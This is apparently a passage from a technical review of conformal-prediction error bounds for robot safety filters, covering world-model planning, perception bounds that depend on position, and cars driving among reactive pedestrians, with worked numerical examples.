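The nominal guarantee is also not strict. In a task where two arms move a rope, the tolerated miss rate was 0.4 and the plan had ten steps. If 0.4 applies to the whole plan, each step may miss up to 4% of the time, and up to four plans in ten may leave their tubes. If it applies to each step, the ten miss rates add up to more than one, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the whole plan.

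### Keeping to familiar states

The second device is an in-domain set, a region of latent states that resemble the calibration data. With μ and Σ_ID as the mean and covariance of the calibration states, it contains every state for which

(s − μ)ᵀ Σ_ID⁻¹ (s − μ) ≤ q_ID.

Nath and colleagues set q_ID at the 90% conformal quantile of this distance and require the whole tube to stay inside the set. Without this constraint, an optimiser searching for actions with a good predicted outcome can steer towards states where the model's errors make the outcome look better than it is. Far from the data, no evidence supports the learned covariance or the scale q. The constraint also excludes about a tenth of the states in the calibration data, some of which may lie on the way to the goal.

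A state can be in the set and still be poorly covered. If the error bound misses 10% of all calibration-like cases, it misses at most 0.1/0.9, or 11%, of those in the set. But the braking car's fast near-wall steps make up only 4% of its log, so they could all be in the set and still have a 39% miss rate. A planner that visited them more often would raise the overall miss rate without leaving the set.

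An ellipsoid can also contain places with no data. If a robot has always driven past a pillar on the left or the right, an ellipsoid around both groups of positions includes the pillar between them. The set depends only on the state, so an unfamiliar action in a familiar state, such as emergency braking at an ordinary speed, passes the test.

### Safety in three arm tasks

Without safety constraints, the new world model and planner reached the goal in 84% of runs with a two-joint arm, 92% when moving a grasped cube and 94% when positioning the rope. The best of three earlier world models had success rates of 41%, 69% and 25%. The success rate was 52% on a fourth task, pushing a T-shaped block, which had no safety test.

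For the safety tests, Nath and colleagues added a constraint to each of the first three tasks. The two-joint arm must not fold back on itself, the gripper holding the cube must stay below 9 cm, and the rope must clear a bump on the table. They ran about 35 random combinations of start and goal per task. Two baselines come from earlier work. The latent safety filter overrides an action when a learned safety value indicates danger, and the latent policy barrier penalises plans that stray from safe training states.

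| Method | Arm: safe | Arm: reached goal | Cube: safe | Cube: reached goal | Rope: safe | Rope: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 100% | 0% | 83% | 54% | 100% |
| Latent policy barrier | 0% | 100% | 0% | 86% | 57% | 100% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 100% | 0% | 89% | 37% | 100% |
| Constraint without error bound | 100% | 97% | 25% | 92% | 78% | 92% |
| Same, with in-domain set | 100% | 97% | 31% | 86% | 69% | 92% |
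| Full method | 100% | 100% | 94% | 97% | 100% | 89% |

The error bound made a large difference for the cube and the rope, the two tasks with a constant covariance. In the two-joint arm task, where the covariance varied with the state, the constraint alone prevented every violation. The experiments therefore support planning with a calibrated margin, but they don't show that a margin adapted to the state is safer than a constant one.

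There is also little evidence that the in-domain set helps on its own. Adding it to the planner without an error bound made two more cube runs safe but three fewer rope runs, differences that could easily be chance. Two fewer cube runs reached the goal. The full method was not tested without the set, so the set's contribution to it is unknown. The full method's caution made it reach the goal less often in the rope task, in 31 of 35 runs compared with all 35 for the unconstrained planner.

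Nath and colleagues report these safety rates but not how often the errors fell inside their ellipsoids, near the constraint or anywhere else. With 35 safe rope runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. The result is still much better than the nominal guarantee for a single plan would suggest, partly because a state can leave its tube without touching the bump and partly because the planner starts again from a new image after every step. Replanning took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds, at least seven times the length of the control step. A simulator can be paused for that long, but a moving robot often cannot. The tests on real arms used the planner without safety constraints.

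### Treating unfamiliar predictions as hazards

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) extends the latent safety filter from the table. That filter computes its safety value from the world model's predictions, which can be dangerously wrong. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that is absent from the training images, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place.

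To detect such predictions, Seo and colleagues train five or ten networks, each of which predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution. They measure how far the distributions disagree beyond the noise that each network predicts. If this disagreement u exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure, as it would a collision. The safety value then accounts for unfamiliar states ahead, so the fallback can take over while the robot can still avoid them.

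They calibrate the threshold on whole runs, because the steps within a run depend on one another:

1. For each calibration run, find the value of u that only a small chosen share of its steps exceeds.
2. Take the conformal quantile of these values across the runs as the threshold.

For a new run from the same distribution as the training data, the share of flagged steps then stays within the chosen limit with probability at least 1−α. This limits false alarms on familiar runs but not the share of hazards that the filter misses, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar situations.

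Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car, with training data from 1,000 runs that never entered the forbidden area. With the calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, the guarantee still held, because a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms, but the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states.

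The same test is relevant to the in-domain set in *Pixels to Proofs*. The detector recognised 56% of unsafe states when it judged only how common the latent state was, and 87% when it also considered the action. Seo and colleagues explain that a world model often maps an unfamiliar situation to a familiar-looking latent state. Their detector and world model differ from those of Nath and colleagues, so the figures may not carry over, but an in-domain set that ignores actions can also accept such unfamiliar situations.

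In a harder simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the earlier filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the earlier one, and the share of runs that timed out rose from 1% to 8%. A version that also counted ordinary noise as uncertainty failed slightly less often, in 18% of runs, but timed out in 28%. Seo and colleagues also had a real arm playing Jenga replay 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and the new filter prevented more of the collapses than the earlier one.

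Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar prediction can still be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026) argue in *When World Models Lie* that disagreement between networks has the same flaw, since it can stay small even when predictions differ from what the robot then observes. Networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

### Calibrating on the failures themselves

A limit on missed hazards requires examples of hazards. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, get theirs from a person who watches runs, often in simulation, and stops each one that becomes unsafe. The last state of each stopped run is an error state. From N error states, they build a warning system in three steps:

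1. For each error state, calculate the distance to the nearest other error state.
2. Take the conformal quantile of these N distances as the threshold r, with ε as the tolerated miss rate.
3. While the robot runs, raise an alert whenever its state is within r of any error state.

Feldman and colleagues prove that this score needs no separate calibration data, which matters when failures are few. With 25 error states, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4%. If they had to reserve ten of the 25 for calibration, it would be 1/11, or about 9%. A refined version of the score subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms without affecting the guarantee.

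That guarantee is conditional on the unsafe cases. For a new run of the same control policy,

P(no alert | the run becomes unsafe) ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.1, the system misses at most a tenth of failures on average over possible sets of error states, no matter how rare failures are. But the guarantee also averages over kinds of failure, so if one failure in ten involves flying under a ladder, the system may miss all of those and catch the rest. An alert counts even if it comes only in the final state, when the run is already unsafe, so the person has to stop runs early enough for a warning to be useful.

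Feldman and colleagues tested the system on a simulated quadrotor whose controller did not know where the obstacles were and crashed in 52% of runs. With ε = 0.2, at most 0.2 × 52%, or about 10%, of all runs should end in a crash without warning. In 50 test runs, 4% did. They also tested it on a policy that steers through a gate using camera images, after a person had stopped 45 of the policy's 200 simulated flights. They tried four ways of compressing the images. The average miss rate stayed below ε with all four, but the number of false alarms differed greatly between them.

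Nath and colleagues also calibrate their safety classifier only on violating images, so its guarantee limits the share of violations that it accepts as safe. That share is averaged over configurations sampled in the simulator, many of them far from the safety boundary. If the violating gripper heights were spread evenly between 9 and 30 cm, a tenth of them would be less than 2.1 cm above the 9 cm limit. A classifier with a 10% miss rate could accept all of these, which are the violations that a planner trying to stay just below the limit is most likely to commit.

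The number of safe states such a classifier rejects depends on the encoder. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe scene to the same latent state, a filter calibrated to rarely accept failures has to reject both.

Feldman and colleagues used their warnings to change the quadrotor's behaviour. When a planned path entered the flagged region, a backup controller steered towards an earlier safe run, and crashes fell from 52% to 6% in 50 simulated runs. When they instead made the original controller treat the region as an obstacle at all times, 36% of runs still crashed. The constrained controller tended to fly along the edge of the region, where the calibration runs had provided little evidence. The planner in *Pixels to Proofs* also imposes its constraints directly. In the cube task, the unconstrained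 arm always lifted the gripper above 9 cm, which Nath and colleagues attribute to the model's training, so the low paths that the constraint requires may be rare in the calibration data.

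## Racing car and mountain car: perception error bounds that depend on position

A camera or LiDAR system can be accurate in one part of a building and poor in another. If the designer knows the robot's true position during the calibration runs, they can measure this variation and set a separate perception error bound for each place. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simulated car that has to climb a hill. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) refined the method and added a racing car that turns a corner using LiDAR. Both papers use the bounds to verify a controller before the car drives. A safety filter could use the same bounds while the car drives, but it would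 have to choose a bound without knowing the car's true position.

### One score per run and region

The output of the perception system is y = g(x) + v, where x is the true state, g(x) is the quantity that the controller needs, such as the car's position, and v is the perception error. The method divides the states into M regions and gives each calibration run a score in each region:

score of run j in region i = largest |v| while run j is in region i.

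If the car enters a region more than once, the score covers all its visits. The region's error bound η_i is the conformal quantile of these scores at a tolerated miss rate α_i. The guarantee requires whole runs to be exchangeable, but not the steps within them. Runs are exchangeable if their starting positions are drawn independently from one distribution and the same controller drives the car in every run under the same conditions.

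For a new run, the guarantee for region i is

P(at some step, the car is in region i and |v| > η_i) ≤ α_i.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if the regional miss rates add up to α, the error stays within the current region's bound throughout the run with probability at least 1−α. Both papers set α, the total across regions, to 5% of runs.

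Dividing the miss-rate budget among regions makes each bound more extreme. With 1,000 calibration runs and a 5% miss rate, a single bound for all states is the 50th largest of the runs' errors. With nine equal shares, each region is allowed a miss rate of 0.56%, so its bound is the fifth largest error there if every run visits it. Using regions therefore narrows the bounds only where errors differ enough between regions to outweigh this effect. Nine shares are still much better than the 50 needed to bound each step of a 50-step run separately.

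### Searching for regions

The regions are boxes, separated by cuts parallel to the coordinate axes. A genetic algorithm chooses where to cut. It starts with 1,000 random candidates, keeps the better half in each of 100 generations, and replaces the rest with combinations and random variations of the survivors. Waite and colleagues give every region an equal share of the failure budget, while Geng and colleagues also let the algorithm choose the shares. Candidates are better if they have a lower value of

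Σ_i n_i η_i Σ_{steps in region i} γ^t.

Here n_i is the number of recorded steps in region i, t is the time step and γ is slightly below 1. The formula favours narrow bounds where the car goes often and early, because uncertainty early in a run accumulates in all later predictions. The search and the calibration use separate sets of runs, for the same reason that LUCCa grows its tree on separate data.

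A reachability analysis then uses these bounds to calculate the set of all states the car could be in at each step. It starts from a set of positions and applies the controller and the known equations of motion, accounting for every perception error within the current region's bound. If none of the sets touches a wall, the car avoids the walls for the whole run with probability at least 95%. Narrower bounds produce smaller sets. When a set straddles the border between two regions, the analysis must follow each part separately, which takes time.

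### Two cars

Mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. A neural network estimates the car's position from a greyscale image. Waite and colleagues trained the network on images with varying contrast but blurred the images during the runs, and its errors then depended strongly on the car's position. They recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps each and used 500 for the search, 1,500 for calibration and 2,000 for testing.

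The racing car is a 1/10-scale vehicle that turns a corner in a hallway. A network uses 21 LiDAR distances to estimate how far the car is from a reference path and how much its heading differs from the path's. A particle filter, which tracks many guesses of the car's position and keeps those that fit the measurements, then improves the estimate. Most of the error occurs near the corner. Geng and colleagues generated 4,000 runs, each 50 steps (five seconds) long, and used 1,000 for the search, 1,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing.

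The regional bounds were compared with a baseline whose bound changes with the time step instead of the position. The size in the table is the sum of the reachable sets' widths for the mountain car and the total area the sets cover for the racing car.

| Car | Bounds | Reachable-set size | Verified distance to wall | Computing time | Test runs with no miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 regions | 9.845 | | 116 h | 95.1% |
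| Mountain car | 7 regions | 4.360 | | 256 h | 95.2% |
| Mountain car | By time step | 5.508 | | 48 h | 94.2% |
| Racing car | 4 regions | 2.648 m² | 16.03 cm | 232 h | 97.3% |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 213 h | 97.5% |
| Racing car | By time step | 2.479 m² | 19.99 cm | 198 h | 94.7% |

For the mountain car, using seven regions made the reachable sets 21% smaller than the baseline's, but the analysis took about five times as long. For the racing car, using nine regions added only about a centimetre to the distance from the wall that the analysis could verify. This is probably because every run reaches the corner at about the same time, so a bound that widens at that time works nearly as well as one that widens at the corner. The starting positions lie in a box of 0.2 by 1 m, the throttle is constant, and the equations of motion give a steady speed of 2.4 m/s, at which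 the car covers a metre in about four steps.

A single bound for all steps did far worse on the mountain car. Waite and colleagues found that the widest reachable set under this bound covered 0.939 units of a track 1.8 units long. The time-based baseline reduced this width to 0.225, and seven well-chosen regions reduced it to 0.115. Where the regions were divided mattered more than how many there were, since five equal regions gave 0.520 and four gave 0.230.

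Waite and colleagues calculated these sets only from the middle fifth of the starting positions. The 95% guarantee for whole runs is also an average, taken over all starting positions, so it ensures only 75% for the middle fifth alone. The rate would be that low only if all the misses came from the middle fifth, and nothing suggests that they did.

The experiments also leave out two causes of error that matter to a safety filter. Both papers cite motion blur at high speed as a reason errors vary with the state, but the mountain-car images had the same blur at every speed. The second cause is tyre slip, which the racing car's equations assume never happens.

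### Missed on a visit

Under the guarantee for region i, the probability that a run both visits the region and has a miss there is at most α_i. A filter designer needs to know how often runs that visit the region have a miss there. As with the miss rates of individual steps, the guarantee allows this rate to be as high as α_i divided by the share of runs that visit.

Whether the bound can fail that often depends on which calibration runs count. Waite and colleagues define a score for each of the N runs, including those that never enter the region. For those runs, the score is the largest error over no steps, which is undefined, but setting it to zero would give the guarantee they state. Geng and colleagues calculate scores for the runs that enter the region, although their notation still lists N scores. They warn that too little data in a region makes its bound infinite, which suggests that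 they count only the runs that enter it.

The choice makes a large difference in rarely visited regions. The following figures assume 1,000 calibration runs and a tolerated miss rate of 1% for the region.

| Runs that visit | Bound if all runs count | Share of visiting runs with a miss | Bound if only visiting runs count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10th largest error | 1% | 10th largest error |
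| 100 | 10th largest error | 10% | Largest error |
| 50 | 10th largest error | 20% | Infinite |
| 9 | Zero | 100% | Infinite |

In the last row, 991 runs have a score of zero, so the 991st smallest score is also zero. The method would treat perception as perfect where it has the least evidence, and would still satisfy its guarantee.

Counting only visiting runs avoids this. A new run that enters the region is exchangeable with the calibration runs that entered it, so at most a share α_i of such runs have a miss there. The guarantee for the whole run still holds, because this condition is stricter than the one the union bound requires. But if nine regions share the 5% budget equally, at least 179 calibration runs must visit each region for its bound to be finite, which is about 18% of the racing car's 1,000.

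The two ways of counting give the same result wherever all runs go. The racing car has to turn the corner in every run, so the corner as a whole is well covered either way. The choice would matter in a strip along the outer wall that only a few runs reach.

The test results do not resolve this, because Geng and colleagues report coverage per run, not per region. With nine regions, 97.5% of the 2,000 test runs had no miss, and 50 had at least one. At most 2.5% of the runs therefore had a miss at the corner, which is a strong result for the place with the largest errors. But if 60 runs came unusually close to the wall, 50 of them could have had a miss there, and the reported coverage would be the same.

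### A narrow bound where the wall is close

The formula that guides the search includes bound widths, visits and time, but not distance to a wall. To illustrate the effect on the failure budget with an invented example, suppose the probability that a run's largest error exceeds e is exp(−e/s), with s = 1 cm on the straight and s = 10 cm at the corner. The bound for a region with budget share α_i is then s · ln(1/α_i).

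| Division of the 5% budget | Straight: share and bound | Corner: share and bound |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.5%, 3.7 cm | 2.5%, 37 cm |
| Smallest sum of the two bounds | 0.45%, 5.4 cm | 4.55%, 31 cm |
| Most of the budget on the straight | 4.5%, 3.1 cm | 0.5%, 53 cm |

Searching for the narrowest bounds puts ten-elevenths of the permitted misses at the corner, because each additional permitted miss narrows the bound ten times as much there. Geng and colleagues intend this effect, and assign lower confidence to regions with large errors to tighten the bounds there. The guarantee for the whole run stays at 95%, but nearly all the permitted misses now occur at the corner, and their racing car comes closest to the wall just after it.

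The actual formula also depends on how long the car stays in each region. The number of steps enters twice, once as n_i and once through the inner sum. Without the factor γ^t, a corner with a fifth of all steps would count one-sixteenth as much as the straight, and the best share for the corner in the example would be 1.9%, with a bound of about 40 cm. The factor γ^t lowers the weight of late steps. For the racing car γ is 0.925, so a step just past the middle of the run counts about an eighth as much as the first one. Both effects can leave a rarely visited corner with a wide and fairly safe bound, but only by accident. A designer who wants to protect the corner could cap the share of the budget that any region beside the safety boundary receives.

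Searching for the shares made little difference. With nine regions, the verified distance was 20.87 cm with equal shares and 20.95 cm with searched shares.

Places without data are a more serious concern. Four cuts in one direction and three in the other divide the racing car's surroundings into 20 boxes, and only nine contained recorded steps. Some of the empty boxes presumably lie beyond the walls. The reachability analysis needs a bound for every state it might include, so Geng and colleagues suggest, as an initial approach, merging each empty box with the neighbour that has the lowest bound.

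If the merge comes before calibration, the guarantee for whole runs still holds, because a new run is unlikely to go where none of the earlier ones did. But a car that enters an empty box has left its usual path, perhaps towards a wall, and nobody has tested its perception there. A filter that used the merged regions would apply the lowest bound among the box's neighbours. The highest neighbouring bound would be more cautious, but it would also lack evidence. An infinite bound would reflect the lack of evidence, but would make it hard to verify anything once a reachable set touched the box.

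### Choosing a region from an estimated position

The error bound depends on the car's true position. A reachability analysis can use such a bound because it computes with every possible true state, but a running filter has only the estimate. *ATOM-CBF* (2025), which concerns filters based on control barrier functions, says the central problem of perception-based safety is that the safety condition requires the true state, which the controller does not have.

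Suppose the bound is 40 cm within 1 m of the corner and 10 cm elsewhere, and the car's estimated distance from the corner is 1.2 m. A filter that looks up the bound for the estimated position uses 10 cm, which places the car between 1.1 and 1.3 m away. But the car could be 0.85 m away, with an error of 35 cm. That error is within the corner's bound, so it doesn't count as a miss, but the true position is outside the filter's interval because the error led the filter to use the smaller bound.

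The calibrated bounds are sufficient to avoid this mistake if the filter uses them differently. Instead of looking up one region, it keeps every state that could have produced the measurement:

all x for which |y − g(x)| ≤ η(x),

where η(x) is the bound of the region containing x. In the example, this set consists of the positions from 1.1 to 1.3 m and those from 0.8 to 1.0 m. It contains the true state whenever the bound for the true region holds, so the guarantee carries over without new calibration data. The filter then has to keep all these positions safe, which makes it more cautious in a band around each difficult region. If one region's bound is infinite, the filter can never rule that region out.

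The measurement must also contain information about which region the car is in. The mountain car's network estimates position, which defines the car's regions. The racing car's regions are areas of the hallway, but its controller receives only the deviation from the reference path, so a filter for this car would also need an estimate of its position along the hallway.

Suganda and Hu avoid looking up the wrong region by defining the regions in terms of the estimate. Their following robot assigns its estimated state to a risk group according to how close the leader appears to be to the limits of the camera's view. A run's score for a group is again its largest error while its estimate is in that group, and runs whose estimates never enter the group are excluded. The robot applies the same rule during calibration and in operation, so it always uses the bound for the group that contains its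 estimate.

The guarantee then covers states that look alike to the robot, even though they may actually differ. Suppose the group contains 1,000 runs in which the leader appears near the centre of the image, but in 20 of them it is really at the edge for a moment. Those 20 runs have very large errors, and a 95% bound for the group can fail in all of them because they make up only 2% of it. The filter also gets no signal to be more cautious in those runs.

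### A bound for every position

*Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) notes that measurement-robust control barrier functions, an established family of filters, use one worst-case error bound for all states. In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (2023), Yang, Pappas and colleagues use conformal prediction to bound the error of a learned state estimate, and build that bound into the controller. According to the survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), Yang and colleagues extend the bound across the state space with an ε-net, a grid that has a point within distance ε of every state. They also assume that the sensor readings and the estimate change continuously with the state.

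The reasoning behind such a grid is short. Take repeated measurements at each grid point x_j and calculate a conformal bound q_j there. Suppose that, for the same sensor noise, moving the robot by some distance changes its estimate by at most L times that distance. At a state x within ε of x_j, the estimate has moved by at most Lε and the true state by at most ε. The error at x is therefore at most

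q_j + (L + 1) ε

with probability at least 1−α. This is coverage at every single state, which the impossibility theorem rules out only for methods that assume nothing about how errors vary. A filter that does not know which grid point is nearest can use the largest q_j, but this is again one worst-case bound for the whole space.

The grid can require many measurements. With L = 5 and ε = 10 cm, the continuity term alone adds 60 cm to the bound. Reducing that term to 5 cm requires an ε of about 8 mm. In a 10 by 2 m hallway, that means roughly 144,000 positions, each with at least 19 measurements for a finite 95% bound. Accounting for the car's heading would require more.

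Yang and co-authors demonstrated their controller on the same type of 1/10-scale car, equipped with LiDAR, but continuity is most doubtful for LiDAR at a corner. If the car moves forward by a centimetre, a laser pulse that previously hit the nearby wall may travel down the next hallway instead, so the measured distance jumps by several metres. Geng and colleagues likewise explain that their network needs a particle filter because small changes in position can change the LiDAR scan dramatically. If the estimate jumps too, no finite L exists. The assumption may therefore hold along most of the hallway but fail where the racing car's largest errors occur.

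### Do whole runs protect every step?

Calibrating on whole runs seems to answer the objection that the bound's failures are concentrated in a few dangerous steps. If the bound holds at every step of 95% of runs, it holds in the dangerous steps of those runs too. This is much stronger than covering 95% of individual steps. If every run includes one hard stop beside a wall, a bound calibrated on individual steps can fail in all of those stops, while one calibrated on whole runs fails in at most 5% of them.

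The argument weakens when only some runs include such a stop. If 5% of runs approach the wall, a 95% bound for whole runs can fail in every one of them. The guarantee also limits only the share of runs with a miss, not how long those runs stay in danger. If the 5% of runs with a miss each spend ten times as many steps beside the wall as the others, they make up about a third of all steps there.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* simulates a car overtaking a slower vehicle while another approaches from the front. The task controller ignores both vehicles, so the filter's fallback has to avoid them. The lower bound on the filter's learned safety value is computed from how much that value overestimates safety in one random state from each of 10,000 runs. Choosing one state per run avoids dependence between steps, but the result is again an average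 over states, and a brief close encounter contributes to it only if the random draw selects a state from that encounter.

The paper therefore adds a second stage that certifies whole runs of the finished filter. If k of N independent runs end in a violation, the lower quantiles of a Beta(N−k, k+1) distribution give the standard exact lower confidence limits on the probability of a safe run. This calculation does not depend on whether the safety value or its error bound is correct.

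In 50 runs, the task controller alone caused a violation 46% of the time. Five separately trained filters reduced this to between 2% and 22%. An ensemble that always followed the filter with the highest lower bound had violations in two of the 50 runs (4%), though the true rate could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence.

Only 46% of the runs needed a filter to stay safe. If all the violations occurred in those runs, the ensemble, which had two, failed in about 9% of them, and the worst single filter failed in almost half. The real figures may be lower, because a filter can also cause violations in runs that would have been safe without it. The worst filter had the widest safety margin, and the authors suspect that it handed control to the fallback so early that the fallback faced states it had not learned to handle.

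The certified rate thus depends on how often the filter has to act. If a more careful task controller needed help in only 5% of runs, and the filter failed in 9% of those, about 0.4% of all runs would have a violation. The certificate would look ten times better, although the filter was no more reliable. Certifying only the runs in which the filter intervenes would remove this effect, but collecting 50 of them with this controller would take about 1,000 runs.

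## Driving among other agents: when the controller changes which states are visited

An error bound's overall miss rate depends on how often the robot visits each kind of state, and the safety filter influences this. A narrow bound may let the controller drive the robot faster and closer to obstacles than during calibration, which can make the bound invalid. People and other robots add to this feedback because they react to what the robot does. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) concludes that engineers generally cannot calibrate such bounds offline. *When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses a different problem, in which the changes come from outside, such as denser traffic or poorer visibility.

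### A bound that changes its own miss rate

The braking car's single 18 cm bound fails in 70% of fast near-wall steps and 7.5% of all others. With 4% of steps near the wall, that makes 10% overall. Suppose the 18 cm margin lets the car use narrow corridors that it avoided during calibration, so that fast near-wall steps rise to 20%. The overall miss rate is then

0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 7.5% = 20%,

twice the tolerated rate, although the model and the floor are the same as before. Near-wall misses rise from 28 to 140 per 1,000 steps.

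Recalibrating on the new log gives a single bound of about 32 cm, but this wider margin may keep the car out of the corridors again. If the near-wall share falls back to 4%, the next recalibration returns the bound to 18 cm. The cycle then repeats because each new bound changes how the car drives, and the log used to set the bound no longer represents that driving.

Separate bounds of 16 cm and 76 cm avoid this cycle. Each fails in 10% of the steps in its region, so the overall miss rate stays at 10% however often the car visits either region. But separate bounds do not protect against changes within a region. Suppose a tenth of the fast near-wall steps are on wet floor. If the near-wall bound fails in 55% of the wet steps and 5% of the dry ones, its average miss rate is 10%. If a new route then puts half of the near-wall steps on wet floor, the region's miss rate rises to 30%.

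Other agents' behaviour can also change while the states stay the same. A pedestrian may wait for an approaching car in the car's first week of service but walk out in front of it in the second, because they have learned that it always brakes. A region defined by positions and speeds does not capture this difference.

### One bound for a pedestrian who reacts

*SPARC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests a safety filter on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The pedestrian walks more cautiously and moves away when the car approaches faster. A neural network predicts the pedestrian's next movement from the past states of the pedestrian and the car, and a single conformal bound turns the prediction into a box. A control barrier function then keeps the car at least 1 m from every point in the box.

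The calibration data come from cars driving at constant speeds between 0 and 15 m/s, whereas the car using the safety filter changes speed to avoid the pedestrian. The two visit different mixes of states, which breaks exchangeability. Giving the network the car's state lets the prediction adapt to the car, but it does not correct this mismatch.

This problem would be hard to detect in the simulation, because the random part of the pedestrian's movement has the same spread in every state. Apart from the network's own errors, a single bound therefore works equally well everywhere, whatever the controller does.

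In 100,000 runs per controller, the car hit the pedestrian 11.2% of the time without a filter and 10.8% with a filter that ignored prediction error. With a tolerated miss rate of 15%, *SPARC* reduced this to 1.62%. The filter therefore failed in roughly 14.5% of dangerous runs (1.62% divided by 11.2%). The closeness of this figure to 15% does not confirm the guarantee, because the figure measures collisions and the guarantee concerns coverage for one prediction step, averaged over all states.

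The box is also smaller than the guarantee requires. Its bounds are about 1.5 standard deviations of the pedestrian's random movement along the road and 1.4 across it. Each bound holds in about 85% of steps, but if the network predicts the average movement well, both hold in the same step only about 73% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues do not report coverage near the pedestrian. They mention that a grid of separate bounds would allow less cautious driving.

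### Regional bounds that allow for a change of states

The same group later built a controller with regional bounds, described in *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The controller uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. The predictor receives the current states of the car and the pedestrian and the car's planned speeds, so the forecast changes with the plan.

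Wang, Feng and colleagues divide these inputs into regions and calculate a separate bound for each region at each of ten forecast steps. They assume covariate shift, meaning that a new controller changes how often each input occurs but not the distribution of errors for a given input.

Within a region, the error distribution may vary, but only gradually. The method measures the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For two inputs x and x′ in one region, this distance must be at most L_R‖x − x′‖. If Δ is the greatest distance between two inputs in the region, no change of controller can shift the region's error distribution by more than

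δ = L_R Δ.

For a tolerated miss rate γ, the controller therefore uses the 1−γ+δ quantile of the region's errors instead of the 1−γ quantile. With γ = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, this is the 90% quantile. Errors exceed it in about 10% of cases under the calibration mix, and this rate rises by at most 5 percentage points under any other mix.

A mix can also consist of a single input, repeated. The argument covers this case too, so the enlarged bound has state-conditional coverage, apart from the variation between calibration sets. The assumption about L_R makes this possible. Robustness within a region is therefore demanding, because a bound that is valid for every mix of states must be valid at each state.

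The method needs δ to be smaller than γ. If inputs differ only in position and L_R is 0.05 per metre, regions must be less than 3 m across for a tolerated miss rate of 15%, and less than 20 cm across for 1%. Dividing the inputs into smaller regions quickly leaves little data in each. With ten forecast steps, the input contains nine planned speeds and the positions of the car and the pedestrian, which make at least 12 numbers. Splitting the range of each of 12 numbers in half gives 4,096 regions, with an average of 49 of the 200,000 calibration cases in each.

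The regions that Wang, Feng and colleagues describe in their tests are speed bands, such as 14 to 15 m/s, and each band includes pedestrians at every distance. Unless the grid also divides positions, Δ is tens of metres, and the theorem applies only if L_R is below about 0.003 per metre.

They acknowledge that errors can change sharply where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing, and this switch may also determine whether a collision occurs. A larger L_R for all regions would cover such places but make the controller more cautious everywhere. They suggest a separate constant for each region as a less cautious alternative, but their method uses a single one.

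### Making the plan agree with its bound

The planner keeps the predicted distance to the pedestrian at 2 m plus the bound or more. Since the planned speeds help to determine the region, the bound jumps when the plan crosses into another region, which standard optimisation methods cannot handle. The controller therefore alternates between planning and looking up bounds:

1. Start with a cautious plan and look up the bounds for its region.
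2. Improve the plan while keeping these bounds fixed.
3. Look up the bounds for the improved plan.
4. If the improved plan violates its own bounds, return to the previous plan. If it satisfies them and no bound has shrunk, accept it. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 until the improvement becomes negligible.

Suppose the cautious plan is to drive at 7 m/s, where the error bound is 1 m, so the car must stay 3 m from the pedestrian's predicted position. Step 2 finds a plan at 14 m/s that passes at 3.5 m. If the bound at that speed is 2.5 m, the car would have to stay 4.5 m away, so it keeps to the 7 m/s plan. A plan at 10 m/s might have satisfied its own bounds, but the procedure stops without checking any intermediate speeds.

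If the starting plan satisfies its own bounds, the plan the controller returns also satisfies its own, which removes the circularity within one planning cycle. But the car plans again after 0.1 s, so it may never drive at the later speeds the forecast depended on. The guarantee covers each forecast step of a plan separately, not a whole crossing.

### Results at the crossing

The simulated pedestrians follow a social force model, in which the car and their destinations act on them like forces. Earlier research had checked this model against recorded pedestrians. Wang, Feng and colleagues ran 200 tests per setting. They compared their conformal controller with an artificial potential field, a classic method that steers by attraction and repulsion, and with an adaptive conformal planner, which corrects its bound while driving. Both conformal methods had a tolerated miss rate of 15%.

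| Controller | Success with 1, 5 and 9 pedestrians | Average speed with 1, 5 and 9 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial potential field | 88.5%, 68.0%, 70.0% | 2.8, 4.5, 3.6 m/s |
| Adaptive conformal planner | 97.0%, 92.5%, 93.5% | 9.6, 7.0, 6.4 m/s |
| Region-wise bounds | 99.5%, 99.5%, 100% | 12.5, 8.4, 7.4 m/s |

In a second set of tests with added wind resistance, both conformal planners succeeded in every run, and the car with region-wise bounds was 22 to 31% faster. However, its planner also used a different optimisation method, so the bounds may not account for the whole difference.

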